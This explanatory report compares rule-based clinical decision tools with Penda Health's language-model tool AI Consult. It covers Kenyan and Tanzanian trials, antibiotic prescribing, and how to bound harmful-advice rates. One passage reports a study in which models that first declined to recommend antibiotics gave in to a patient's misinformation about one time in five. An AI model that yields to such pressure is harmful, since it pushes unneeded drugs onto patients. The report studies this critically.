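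Beynon and colleagues offer several explanations. Workers who recognised severe illness may have given a single dose before referral to children who never reached a hospital and would have been better served by a full course at home. A normal oxygen reading may have reassured workers about a child with other signs of severe illness. The facilities with the new tools may also have seen sicker children. Withheld antibiotics are unlikely to be the cause, since antibiotic prescribing hardly changed in this trial. Whatever the explanation, referral was failing. Workers with the protocol referred 46 of the 93 children aged 2 to 59 months with dangerously low oxygen, and only nine of those families reported going to a hospital.

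## Studies of language-model advice in Kenyan clinics

All three studies of AI Consult, Penda Health's language-model tool, took place in Penda's own clinics. Korom and colleagues compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who didn't. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had doctors review records from an earlier version of the tool. Mostly the same team then ran the randomised trial that Agweyu and colleagues published in June 2026.

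| | Quality-improvement study | Record review | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | January to April 2025 | July to September 2024 | April to July 2025 |
| Version of AI Consult | Automatic alerts | Advice at the press of a button | Automatic alerts |
| Size | 39,849 visits, 106 clinicians | 1,469 records | 9,691 patients, 103 clinical officers |
| Group without the tool | Yes | No | Yes |
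| Who judged the care | 108 physicians | Kenyan medical officers | Six Kenyan family physicians |

Penda staff co-wrote all three studies. OpenAI funded the quality-improvement study, helped analyse it, and selected the physicians who rated the visits. Penda's human resources department recruited the raters for the record review, and two of the four people who set the reference answers for training them worked at Penda. The trial, which PATH sponsored with money from the Gates Foundation, was more independent. But two of its authors hold stock options in Penda, and OpenAI, which had no role in the trial, gave Penda computing credits and technical advice while Penda developed the tool. The senior author, Bilal Mateen, is PATH's chief AI officer and, according to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), is working to bring the tool to health systems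 around the world.

### Fewer errors in the notes

For the quality-improvement study, Penda gave the automatic version to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The paper reports 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. Physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits using the notes, test results, diagnosis and treatment plan, without knowing which group each visit came from. They scored each part of the visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error.

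The main results cover visits from March onwards, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than those without it. They also made 32% fewer errors in taking histories and 10% fewer in ordering tests. But errors remained common. Judging from the published figures, raters saw a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

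The raters often disagreed about what counted as an error. Two physicians independently rated 1,387 of the visits, and their kappa for treatment errors was 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With errors in about half of all visits, two physicians agreed on whether there was a treatment error about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Random disagreement of this kind is more likely to hide part of a real difference than to create a false one. The physicians may also have favored longer notes, which is a bigger worry. By the end of the study, the typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it, and the largest improvement was in history-taking, where the score depends most on how much the clinician writes down. Two OpenAI models that rated the visits found 19% and 22% fewer treatment errors with the tool, a larger effect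 than the physicians found. Korom and colleagues suggest that when a model reviews clinicians' notes all day, they may learn to write what a model rates highly.

The tool also did little until Penda's managers introduced coaching and peer rankings. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, and the confidence interval included zero. For the other clinicians, the software logged alerts without showing them, so Penda could compare the two groups. At first, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved. After the coaching and rankings began, the share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. The individual coaching and rankings went to clinicians with the tool, so the study measures the combined effect of the tool and the coaching.

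Those clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts, since the share of their visits in which the first alert was red fell from 45% to 35%. However, visits were longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

Patients fared about the same in both groups. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but the difference was not significant and fewer than four in ten patients answered the follow-up call. What patients do after a visit can also be a misleading measure of good prescribing. Patients given a medicine that raters judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those given only appropriate ones (12.3%).

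Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven of them about patients whose clinicians had the tool. Korom and colleagues found no case in which the tool's advice created a new risk, but the reports include one death in each group. The patient who died in the group without the tool was a young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse. The tool had generated alerts recommending a closer check of the heart and lungs, but they were hidden from the clinician. The patient who died in the other group was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. Red alerts recommended giving oxygen, but the clinician may never have seen them because the pop-ups did not appear reliably in those early weeks. The tool also missed the problem in three other cases, one of which involved a medicine that is unsafe in the first trimester of pregnancy.

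### Helpful and harmful advice in 1,469 records

The record review covers the earlier version of AI Consult, which clinicians used in 47% of visits between July and September 2024. For each sampled visit, a doctor compared the note written before the advice, the advice itself and the final note. The review had no comparison group, and clinicians may have asked for help mainly with harder cases.

Before the tool gave any advice, 547 of the 1,469 records (37%) contained a safety concern, and in 137 of those the possible harm was severe or life-threatening. Inappropriate medicines were the most common problem.

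Hallucinations, which the review defines as fabricated or clinically inaccurate content, appeared in 50 replies (3.4%). Some were simple misreadings. The model expanded "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although this is normal at Nairobi's altitude. A more worrying reply stated that a patient had no signs of dehydration when the note did not mention hydration, so a clinician who trusted it might not check.

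The doctors judged that 115 replies (7.8%) contained potentially harmful recommendations, 37 of them a major concern and 78 a minor one. Clinicians fully adopted this advice in 25 cases and partly adopted it in 42, so 67 of the 115 recommendations reached the final notes in some form. Penda's quality team checked later records and incident reports and found no patient who had come to harm as a result.

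In 118 records (8.0%), the advice reduced a risk that was already in the clinician's note. The abstract describes the risk as "fully mitigated" in all 118, but the detailed results show that the advice removed it in 67 (4.6% of all records) and only lowered it in the other 51.

### How advice can match the guidelines and still be harmful

The doctors also judged that 1,455 of the 1,469 replies (99%) were in line with local guidelines. Because only 14 were not, at least 101 of the 115 harmful replies must have counted as following them.

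The scoring method partly explains how replies could be rated as both following guidelines and harmful. Agweyu and colleagues counted a reply as following guidelines if reviewers answered "yes" or "mostly", and as harmful if they had major or minor concerns. A reply could run to several paragraphs on diagnosis, tests and treatment. If nine of its suggestions followed the guideline and the tenth was a dangerous drug, it would count as both.

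A guideline also helps only if the clinician is considering the right illness. Of the harmful replies, 54 included inappropriate medicines, but 37 left out a critical possible diagnosis and 17 gave a wrong diagnosis. The review describes a reply about a 28-year-old woman with pain in the lower right abdomen that did not mention a pregnancy test. Even if every suggestion in such a reply were correct for appendicitis, the clinician could still miss an ectopic pregnancy, which can be fatal.

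Some of the harm ratings are also debatable. One doctor accounted for 10 of the 37 major concerns, and only a tenth of the records had a second rater. The team later audited the major cases and found that many were judgement calls. Most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment the clinician had already written down, and few involved a new dangerous suggestion. The 7.8% may therefore overstate how often the model introduced a new danger. But the 99% is a poor measure of safety, because it hardly separates the harmful replies from the others.

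Agweyu and colleagues report that clinicians took up 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. Inertia may explain some of this apparent preference for bad advice, since clinicians changed nothing in response to the model in 62% of visits. To benefit from good advice about a risky plan, a clinician has to change the plan, but an endorsement of a bad plan can reach the final note if the clinician simply leaves the plan alone. In 362 records, the model gave helpful guidance about an existing risk and the clinician did not act on it.

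### The trial's main result

The trial randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use the automatic version and 51 to work without it, which provided the comparison group that the record review lacked. Research assistants, who did not know which officers had the tool, phoned patients on days 3 and 14. They lost contact with only about 1% of patients, whereas the quality-improvement study lost track of most. Two of the six family physicians then reviewed each reported event, also without knowing whether the officer had the tool. Treatment failure meant returning to primary care with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned hospital or emergency care, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death.

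Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.08. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because treatment failure was rare, the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio, so the adjusted figure suggests about 23% fewer failures with the tool, whereas the raw counts suggest slightly more.

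The two figures can differ in direction because the groups saw their patients in different clinics. An invented example with two clinics shows how:

| | Treatment failures without the tool | Treatment failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 16 of 400 (4.0%) | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) |

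In each clinic, the failure rate is a quarter lower with the tool. But most patients in the tool group attended clinic A, where failure is more common whoever sees the patient, so the combined rate is higher with the tool. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and comparing patients within each clinic removes it.

Patients in the real trial were just as unevenly split. At the Zimmerman clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401. At Pipeline, officers with the tool saw 90 and those without it saw 585. The quality-improvement study had split clinicians evenly within each clinic, whereas the trial seems to have randomised officers across the whole network. The adjusted analysis also accounts for differences between individual officers, so one officer with an unusual number of failures affects the result less than in the raw total.

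The adjusted figure is therefore the fairer comparison, but it depends on a statistical model fitted to only 196 failures, about 12 per clinic. Agweyu and colleagues report that the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker support than it sounds, because their method pulls a clinic's estimate towards the overall average when the clinic has few failures. They estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Michigan Public reports "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant, but readers could easily miss that more patients had a treatment failure with the tool than without it.

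The trial may also have underestimated the tool's effect. It began four days after the quality-improvement study ended, in largely the same clinics, so many of the officers without the tool had probably used it before. If they had already learned to avoid triggering red alerts, the two groups would have differed less. However, the trial added no incentives to use the tool, which made it closer to ordinary clinic practice.

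### Better notes, but little change in prescribing

The panel also graded 2,000 visits from the notes. For visits with the tool, the odds of a higher rating were 1.74 times as great for the diagnosis (confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36) and 1.71 times as great for the treatment plan (1.25 to 2.34). The University of Birmingham stresses that the physicians didn't know who had used the tool. But the software let officers copy its suggestions into the record, so some of the text that earned the higher grades may have come from the model.

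However, the tool did not clearly improve several specific decisions that the trial could count. Among patients with a temperature of 38°C or more, 110 of 145 (76%) got an antibiotic with the tool, compared with 135 of 170 (79%) without it. Correct antibiotic use, which includes correctly withholding the drug, was 42% with the tool and 46% without it. Neither difference was significant. The trial also found no clear improvement in malaria prescribing, new diagnoses of high blood pressure or the detection of malnutrition in children.

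The trial had only 315 feverish patients, so it could easily have missed a modest fall in antibiotic prescribing. Even without allowing for clustering, the interval runs from about 13 percentage points lower with the tool to 6 points higher. But a fall of 46 points, which ePOCT+ achieved among Tanzanian children, is very unlikely in these patients.

Antibiotic spending averaged $3.85 per patient without the tool and was 15 US cents lower with it (confidence interval 4 to 25 cents). The saving exceeds the 4 cents per patient that the model costs to run. But the finding is tentative, because the team chose this analysis after the trial and compared several types of medicine without correcting for multiple comparisons. Officers may have prescribed fewer antibiotics to patients without a fever or picked cheaper ones. The University of Birmingham attributes the saving to "more cost-conscious prescribing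 choices", while Agweyu and colleagues leave both explanations open. The distinction matters because a cheaper antibiotic can drive resistance just as much as an expensive one.

### How clinicians responded to red alerts

The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. It rated 40 neutral, 31 somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 11 plainly so, for a total of 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. But it found the clinicians' response to the alert unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

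That figure does not mean that officers ignored seven in ten alerts. The trial's breakdown shows that most of the criticism fell on officers who had followed only part of the advice:

| Response to the red alert | Cases | Panel found it justified | Panel found it unjustified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 195 | 180 | 15 |
| Followed partly | 573 | 86 | 487 |
| Not followed | 232 | 18 | 214 |

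The physicians nearly always wanted the officer to do everything the alert recommended. They may be right, since they thought most of the alerts were sound. But they judged from the record, and an officer who skipped a recommended test because the patient couldn't pay or had already left might not have written down the reason.

Alerts can also prompt a clinician to examine a patient again. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old with a fever and stuffy nose who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert about the baby's fast heart rate led Njeri to listen to the heart and hear a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital heart defect. Njeri finds the advice helpful about half the time and seldom wrong.

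### What "safe" can mean here

According to the trial's abstract, the tool "was safe". This is consistent with Agweyu and colleagues' caution about safety equivalence only if "safe" is read narrowly. In the trial, it mainly means that reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events (27 hospital admissions and six deaths) to the tool. This is reassuring about direct harm from the tool's advice, but less informative about harm from missing alerts, because reviewers can trace harm more easily to bad advice than to missing advice.

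"Safe" could also mean that serious harm was no more common with the tool. In the main analysis, 14 patients with the tool died or were admitted to hospital, compared with 17 without it. The adjusted odds ratio was again 0.77, with an interval from 0.30 to 1.94. The true effect could range from a fall of about two-thirds to nearly a doubling, or roughly three more deaths or admissions per 1,000 patients. The trial also excluded patients who needed emergency treatment or referral on arrival, for whom a wrong or missing alert could matter most.

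The evidence on treatment failure is stronger. The upper end of AI Consult's adjusted interval, 1.08, is well below the non-inferiority limit of 1.3 used in the Tanzanian trial of ePOCT+, so AI Consult would have met that standard. But applying a limit after seeing the results gives weaker evidence than setting one beforehand, and this comparison relies entirely on the adjusted analysis. AI Consult also had less opportunity to cause the harm that the ePOCT+ trial was designed to detect, because it hardly changed how many feverish patients got antibiotics.

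A last possible meaning is that the advice was sound. The trial's review supports this for red alerts, but a false green tick may be more dangerous than a false alarm because it signals to the officer that nothing is wrong. In the quality-improvement study, Korom and colleagues report that physicians found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the tool's final treatment rating was green.

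## Why the antibiotic results differ

The kind of software can't fully explain why the antibiotic results differ, because results also vary widely among fixed protocols. Health workers in Tanzania recorded antibiotics for 23% of children when they used ePOCT+, a fixed protocol, and for 70% under usual care. AI Consult, which uses a language model, made almost no difference among feverish patients in Nairobi, but the fixed protocol in Cambodia, which included a CRP test and an oximeter, achieved about as little.

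The Tanzanian and Kenyan trials had similar health workers, mostly clinical officers with two or three years of training, but differed in most other ways:

| | ePOCT+ in Tanzania | AI Consult in Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the antibiotic figures | 33,586 new consultations with sick children under 15 | 315 patients of any age with a temperature of 38°C or more |
| Clinics | Government or government-designated, rural and semi-urban | One private urban network |
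| New tests and devices | CRP, haemoglobin, oximeter | None |
| Timing of the advice | Before the worker settles on a treatment | After the officer fills in each part of the record |
| Feedback to staff | Visits, messages and comparisons with other facilities | Nothing beyond the network's usual audits |

### What the tests contributed

The comparison of e-POCT with ALMANACH is the best evidence on how the content of the rules affects antibiotic prescribing. Keitel and colleagues chose ALMANACH, which also ran on Android, to keep the format the same. The study clinicians switched tools every two weeks and departed from the algorithm only once in the trial. The difference in prescribing, 11.5% with e-POCT and 29.7% with ALMANACH, therefore comes from the rules and the tests built into them.

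CRP testing accounted for much of e-POCT's reduction in antibiotic prescribing. The tool classified 439 children as having a non-severe lower respiratory infection. Only 10 had a CRP of 80 mg/L or more, and the tool classified the other 429 as viral. If breathing signs alone had justified an antibiotic, up to 429 more of the 1,586 children would have received one, and the prescribing rate could have reached 39%.

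But even without CRP testing, only 29.7% of children managed with ALMANACH received an antibiotic, compared with 94.9% under usual care. The comparison with usual care wasn't randomised, and the clinicians using ALMANACH worked for the study. Still, it suggests that rules account for most of the fall when clinicians follow them closely, and that better tests add a smaller but useful reduction. Putting the rules on a screen may add very little, since ALMANACH did about as well on paper as on a phone in its later pilot.

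CRP testing alone seems to reduce antibiotic prescribing less than a package of measures does. *A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care* notes that the Tanzanian package had a larger effect than programmes that relied on a single measure. In Cambodia, more than a third of patients with a CRP below 10 mg/L still got an antibiotic. Oximeters probably explain little of the fall in prescribing in Tanzania, since prescribing hardly changed in the TIMCI facilities that received them.

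### Training, mentoring and feedback

Refresher training can't explain the Tanzanian result, because both groups received equivalent training on the IMCI booklet. Both also got tablets, plus any scales, thermometers and arm bands they lacked. Staff in the usual-care facilities still prescribed antibiotics to 70% of children.

However, only the ePOCT+ facilities had mentoring. The team visited every two to three months, called or messaged three or four times a month, and showed staff how their prescribing compared with other facilities'. The trial can't separate the effect of this mentoring from the effect of the rules.

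A later trial could partly do so. Unisanté's *Impact of medAL-mentor, a Real-time Mentoring and Benchmarking Tool, on Antibiotic Prescription* describes 40 Tanzanian facilities, all new to ePOCT+. Half got a dashboard comparing their performance with others', plus calls and visits aimed at the problems it revealed. The other half got routine messages and site visits. The trial aimed to include 37,000 children and is registered as completed, but no results seem to have appeared. It would not show how ePOCT+ performs without any mentoring, since both groups had some.

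Feedback alone has had small effects elsewhere. In *The Effectiveness of Interactive Dashboards to Optimise Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*, Garzón-Orjuela, Parveen and colleagues (2023) reviewed ten studies, and prescribing fell slightly in seven of them. The reviewers caution that a dashboard may not be enough by itself. Feedback alone is therefore unlikely to have produced the fall of 46 percentage points in Tanzania, but it may have persuaded workers to follow the tool.

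How often workers follow the tool varies a great deal. In the Rwandan trial, ePOCT+ had not recommended about a quarter of the antibiotics that workers prescribed while using it. At a prescribing rate of 24.5%, that is about 6 in every 100 children, or roughly 8% of those for whom the tool recommended no antibiotic, compared with 45.6% in Cambodia. The gap is very wide, even though the Rwandan figure leaves out consultations that workers didn't complete in the app, where they may have prescribed more freely. Wynberg and colleagues conclude that their tool needs better training, closer adaptation to the local health sector and more involvement of the workers who use it.

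Language models need the same kind of support. In Penda's first study, clinicians left fewer red alerts unresolved only after coaching and peer rankings began. Korom and colleagues attribute their results partly to this "active deployment". The later trial did not use such incentives, and it gave AI Consult less support than ePOCT+ had in Tanzania.

### Advice before and after the decision

ePOCT+ collects the findings and then proposes a treatment, so a worker who wants to give an antibiotic against its advice has to add one. With AI Consult, the officer has already typed in the antibiotic when the model comments on it, and can keep it by closing the alert. The tool that Abaluck and colleagues tested in Nigeria also comments on a plan the worker has already drafted. People tend to leave a default alone, which would favour fewer antibiotics with ePOCT+ and the original prescription with AI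 Consult.

The observed consultations in Tanzania fit this explanation. Tan and colleagues found that ePOCT+ raised the share of symptoms and signs that workers checked by only 15 percentage points after adjustment, yet antibiotic prescribing in these consultations fell by about 39. More careful examinations can hardly explain such a large fall. The proposed treatment probably mattered more, though mentoring could also have contributed. But the Cambodian tool also guided workers to a recommendation and had little effect, so good timing isn't sufficient. None of these trials gave workers the same advice at two different points in the visit.

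The AI Consult trial's main results also don't show how often the model objected to an antibiotic for a feverish patient. If it approved most of the prescriptions, its advice was at fault. If it objected and officers prescribed the drug anyway, the problem was persuasion, and a better model might not help much. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release the notes and the model's replies for the 2,000 visits that physicians graded, which should help settle this.

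### Patients, clinics and the small Kenyan sample

Agweyu and colleagues suggest that prescribing antibiotics for fever may be an ingrained habit, or that the feverish group was too small to show a change. The small sample can't explain such a wide gap from the results in Tanzania. Habit is plausible, but a good tool can overcome it in the right conditions, as in the e-POCT trial, where every child had a fever and few got an antibiotic.

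They also note that Penda's audits and peer review may have left less room for improvement. That explanation is reasonable for care in general, but not for antibiotics. The physicians appear to have judged an antibiotic appropriate for only 48 of the 135 feverish patients who received one without the tool, and 29 of the 110 who received one with it. By that measure, about two-thirds of the prescriptions without the tool and three-quarters of those with it were unnecessary. Among the patients who did need an antibiotic, the physicians judged the prescription poor or unsafe for 14 of 48 without the tool and 5 of 29 with it. The model may have helped officers choose the drug or dose, but the numbers are too small to tell.

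Officers with and without AI Consult worked in the same clinics and could exchange ideas, and a configuration error briefly gave some of the comparison group access to the tool. Both would make the groups more alike. But officers without the tool prescribed antibiotics to 79% of feverish patients, so they are unlikely to have learned restraint from it.

Age may matter more, since most of Penda's patients were adults and the Tanzanian trial had none. ePOCT+ reduced prescribing by at least 25 percentage points in every planned age group, including children aged 5 to 14, so its effect is not limited to the under-fives whom IMCI covers. Whether the effect would extend to adults is unknown. About a third of the Cambodian patients were 15 or older, but the tool tested there had no clear effect overall.

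The effect of clinic type is just as hard to separate from the other differences between the trials. The Tanzanian trial excluded private facilities, and the government ones provide free care to children under five, including antibiotics. Private patients may expect a medicine because they are paying, though neither trial tested this. Fixed protocols can influence prescribing in Nairobi too. *Enhancing quality of health care delivered to under 5 children in Kibra* reports that health workers in an informal settlement there had often given costly broad-spectrum antibiotics for pneumonia, but prescribed more amoxicillin after they received an IMCI-based tool with training and supervision. That is better prescribing, but it doesn't mean that fewer children got an antibiotic.

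The evidence is strongest that health workers' willingness to follow a tool strongly affects antibiotic prescribing, and that good tests and rules can reduce prescribing further when workers follow the tool. The effects of age and clinic type are still speculative.

### Whether language models overprescribe

A language model might also recommend too many antibiotics. *Clinical Safety of AI-Generated Antibiotic Prescribing Advice*, a 2026 study, tested five models on 1,000 simulated patients with viral infections. The researchers first asked an ordinary medical question and, if the model declined to recommend an antibiotic, followed up with misinformation in favour of one. Of the responses, 76.2% followed the guidelines, 6.6% recommended an antibiotic at once, and 17.3% recommended one after the misinformation. Models that declined at first therefore changed their answer nearly one time in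 five. Many of the unnecessary prescriptions were for broad-spectrum drugs.

The test includes only viral infections, so a program that never recommended antibiotics would get a perfect score. It is also easier than a clinic, where an officer first has to work out whether a fever is viral. The misinformation imitates a patient pressing for a drug online rather than a health worker asking for help. Susceptibility to pressure still matters for a tool like AI Consult, because the notes it receives often include an antibiotic the officer has already chosen, though this is gentler pressure than misinformation.

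When the test also includes bacterial infections, models have done about as well as doctors at deciding whether to prescribe an antibiotic. Nguyen, Amin and colleagues (2025), in *GP or ChatGPT?*, gave 24 short case descriptions to six models and to one general practitioner each from Ireland, the UK, the US and Norway. Half of the patients needed an antibiotic. Judged by US guidelines, the models made the right decision in 88% to 100% of cases. The doctors, judged by their own countries' guidelines, did so in 83% to 92%. A single case changes a score by about four percentage points and there were only four doctors, so the study can't rank the two groups.

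The models were much worse at local details. Under Norwegian guidelines, none of them got the dose and duration right more than 17% of the time, while the four doctors were right 50% to 75% of the time under their own guidelines. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 92% of the time under UK guidelines, so performance depended heavily on both the model and the country. All six models are now out of date, and newer ones may reproduce national guidelines more accurately. A rule engine doesn't depend on a model's recall, because its developers enter the national dose directly.

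Other evidence favors language models. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* (2026) compared a model with hospital doctors on 493 past admissions in Bucharest. The researchers wrote rules for when a patient's condition justified certain broad-spectrum drugs. Doctors broke these rules in 17.0% of admissions, and the model's recommendations would have broken them in 4.9%. The model didn't seem to achieve this by choosing drugs that were too weak. In the 158 admissions where laboratory results allowed a check, the model's choice was active against the bacteria in 110 and the doctors' choice in 97.

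The study included only patients whose doctors had given them an antibiotic, and the model recommended one for all but five of the 493. The result therefore mainly concerns which antibiotic to give, not whether to give one. The model's prompt also included data on local antibiotic resistance, which a rural clinic is unlikely to have. The researchers add that a model may look good on such a test because it tends to follow guideline defaults, whereas doctors worry about undertreating a very sick patient.

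None of these three studies gave a model's advice to frontline health workers. They give little reason to think that models are more likely than doctors to recommend antibiotics, but they suggest that a model may be too ready to agree with someone who wants an antibiotic.

### Recorded consultations in Rwanda

The Rwandan study of recorded consultations comes closest to a direct comparison. Under the protocol by Menon and colleagues, 50 community health workers in each of two districts record their visits while following the national decision algorithm as usual. In Nyabihu, more than 900 workers already had the algorithm in a phone app, while those in Musanze still used paper.

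Software transcribes each recording and translates it from Kinyarwanda into English. The researchers remove the worker's decisions and give the rest to GPT-4, which decides whether to refer the patient, lists five possible diagnoses and proposes a plan. Twelve general practitioners, in panels of three, read the same transcript and decide whether the patient needed referral. The researchers then score the worker and the model against the panel. The panels judge each referral again after learning how the patient fared by day 5 or day 14.

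The planned 800 consultations are enough to detect a difference of 15 to 20 percentage points in correct referrals. The researchers thought a difference that large was realistic because, in the earlier Rwandan test on written questions, general practitioners were right in about 73% of cases and the best models in about 92%. They expected results in late 2025, but none seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

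Even if the model clearly did better, the antibiotic question would remain open, because the main outcome is referral and the panels grade treatment plans only for the model. The recordings also contain answers to questions that the national algorithm told the worker to ask, so the model benefits from the protocol it is compared with. The panels have only the words, so they may think a worker was wrong to refer a child because the child looked very ill, although the follow-up information should correct some of these cases.

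In PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers*, the head of the Rwanda Biomedical Centre hopes to learn how "real-time" guidance could improve workers' decisions. The study can't show that directly, because the workers never see the model's advice.

### What a fair trial would need

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned frontline health workers to a fixed protocol or a language model. A fair trial would give both groups the same tests, training and mentoring, include patients of the same ages in similar clinics, and deliver the advice at the same point in the visit. Observers would count the prescriptions, since health workers' own records can miss some. Before the trial began, the researchers would set a non-inferiority limit for recovery. A third group with the tests and mentoring but neither tool would show how much the tests and mentoring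 achieve by themselves.

Researchers would still face a difficult choice about what information to give the model. Giving it only the answers to the protocol's questions would isolate the source of the advice but remove the model's main advantage, its ability to use free text. If it received a free-text note instead, the two tools would differ both in the patient information they have and in how they turn it into advice. The first design would be better for studying rules and models in general, while the second would be more useful to a ministry choosing between finished products.

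Such a trial would also have to be large, because clinics differ widely in their prescribing. In the Tanzanian trial, ρ, which measures how alike patients in the same facility are, was 0.3 for antibiotics. When each clinic sees many patients, the number of clinics needed per group is roughly ρ times the number of patients an individually randomised trial would need. An individually randomised trial would need about 325 patients per group to detect a difference between 25% and 35% with the usual 80% power, so a trial that randomised clinics would need about 98 clinics per group. For a difference between 25% and 45%, it would need about 26. Having the same clinicians alternate between tools, as Keitel and colleagues did, would require far fewer clinics, but habits learned from one tool could carry over to the other.

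## How much testing each kind of tool needs

Both kinds of tool need a trial to show whether following their advice helps patients. Before running one, developers have to check that the software gives the advice they intended. They can check this completely for written rules, at least one branch at a time, but for a language model they can only estimate how often the advice goes wrong.

### Running every case through the rules

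A branch of a fixed protocol that takes ten yes-or-no answers has 2^10 = 1,024 possible sets of answers, and a computer can run all of them in well under a second. Measurements add cases, but the number stays finite. The IMCI cough branch, leaving wheeze aside, depends on age in months (58 values from 2 to 59), breathing rate (81 values if the app accepts 20 to 100), six danger signs and chest indrawing. This gives 58 × 81 × 2^6 × 2, or about 600,000 cases, which a laptop can still run quickly.

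A full run needs something to compare each result with. A second programmer can code the same rules independently and look for cases where the two versions give different results. Clinicians can state what must always be true, for example that every child with a danger sign gets a referral, and the computer can search for exceptions. A check that every dose of amoxicillin reaches 40 mg per kilogram would expose the conflict between WHO's formula and its weight bands, though clinicians would still have to decide which rule is right.

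Whole protocols are harder to test, because each extra yes-or-no answer doubles the number of cases. Sixty answers give about 10^18 combinations, which would take a computer over 36,000 years to run at a million a second. Developers can avoid running every combination by testing separate branches one at a time, or by using a solver, a program that proves a statement about the rules without running each case. They can also focus on cutoffs. A rule that compares the breathing rate with 40 gives the same result for 41 and 44, so a few tests on either side of 40 cover the rest. The more than 500 invented cases that Tan and colleagues ran through ePOCT+ were a sample, so they could have missed an odd combination of findings.

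Even a complete run doesn't show how people use the app. In early field tests of ePOCT+, clinicians didn't always understand why it had given a diagnosis, which could happen even if the software followed its rules perfectly.

### Sampling a language model's replies

Testers can't list every note a health worker might write, because even a 20-word note drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000 words has 10^60 possible versions. They can't rely on cutoffs either, because a model that handles a breathing rate of 44 correctly might fail at 45, or at 44 when the worker words the note differently. They have to sample notes, ask doctors to review the model's replies, and estimate the rate of harmful advice from those reviews.

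If a model gives harmful advice at a true rate *p*, and the reviews are independent, the chance of finding none in *n* reviews is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

| Reviews with no harmful reply | Highest rate still plausible |
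|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

A single harmful reply raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so a developer who finds one needs around 4,700 reviews in total to support a limit of 1 in 1,000. The test is also hard to pass, because a model with a true rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has only a 5% chance of producing no harmful replies in 3,000 reviews. For an 80% chance, its true rate would have to be about 1 in 13,000.

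Penda's early audit of AI Consult was too small to rule out occasional harmful replies. Korom and colleagues report that Penda's quality team scored the replies in 100 random cases from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). One case had too little documentation to judge. Of the other 99 replies, 64 scored 5, 21 scored 4 and 14 scored 3. OpenAI accurately summarizes this as many helpful outputs and no harmful ones, but the result is also compatible with a true harmful-reply rate of 3%. Penda now has more than 1,000 visits a day, so if 3% of visits produced a harmful reply, about 30 patients a day would receive one. The audit was a sensible first check for frequent, obvious problems, but it was weak evidence for a wider rollout, although Korom and colleagues cite it as one reason for Penda's confidence.

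In the later review by Agweyu and colleagues, doctors found potentially harmful recommendations in 7.8% of replies. Both the audit and this review covered the first version of AI Consult, which clinicians opened with a button. But the review used records from July to September 2024, included only replies from the prompt that produced the longest ones, and relied on doctors recruited for the purpose. If the rate had also been 7.8% during the audit, the chance of 99 clean replies would have been about 1 in 3,000, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

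The difference in scoring is a better explanation for the different results. Penda's team gave each reply a single score, so a useful reply with one bad suggestion might still have earned a 3 or a 4, whereas the later reviewers had to answer a separate question about harmful recommendations. They rated only 2.5% of replies a major concern. At that rate, a sample of 99 replies would contain no major concerns about 8% of the time, so the two results are compatible if Penda's team reserved its lowest scores for serious problems. A finding that a sample contained no harmful replies is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the reviewers defined harm.

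The 3/*n* bound also assumes that reviewers notice every harmful reply. If they miss half, 3,000 reviews that find no harm support a limit of only 1 in 500. The bound also applies only to the average rate across the patients sampled. The later review found no harmful reply among its 14 patients aged 60 or over, and its table gives the confidence interval as 0% to 0%, but with so few patients the true rate could have been as high as 19%. Groups at special risk, such as young infants and pregnant women, need separate samples.

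### Why rare outcomes need over 100,000 patients

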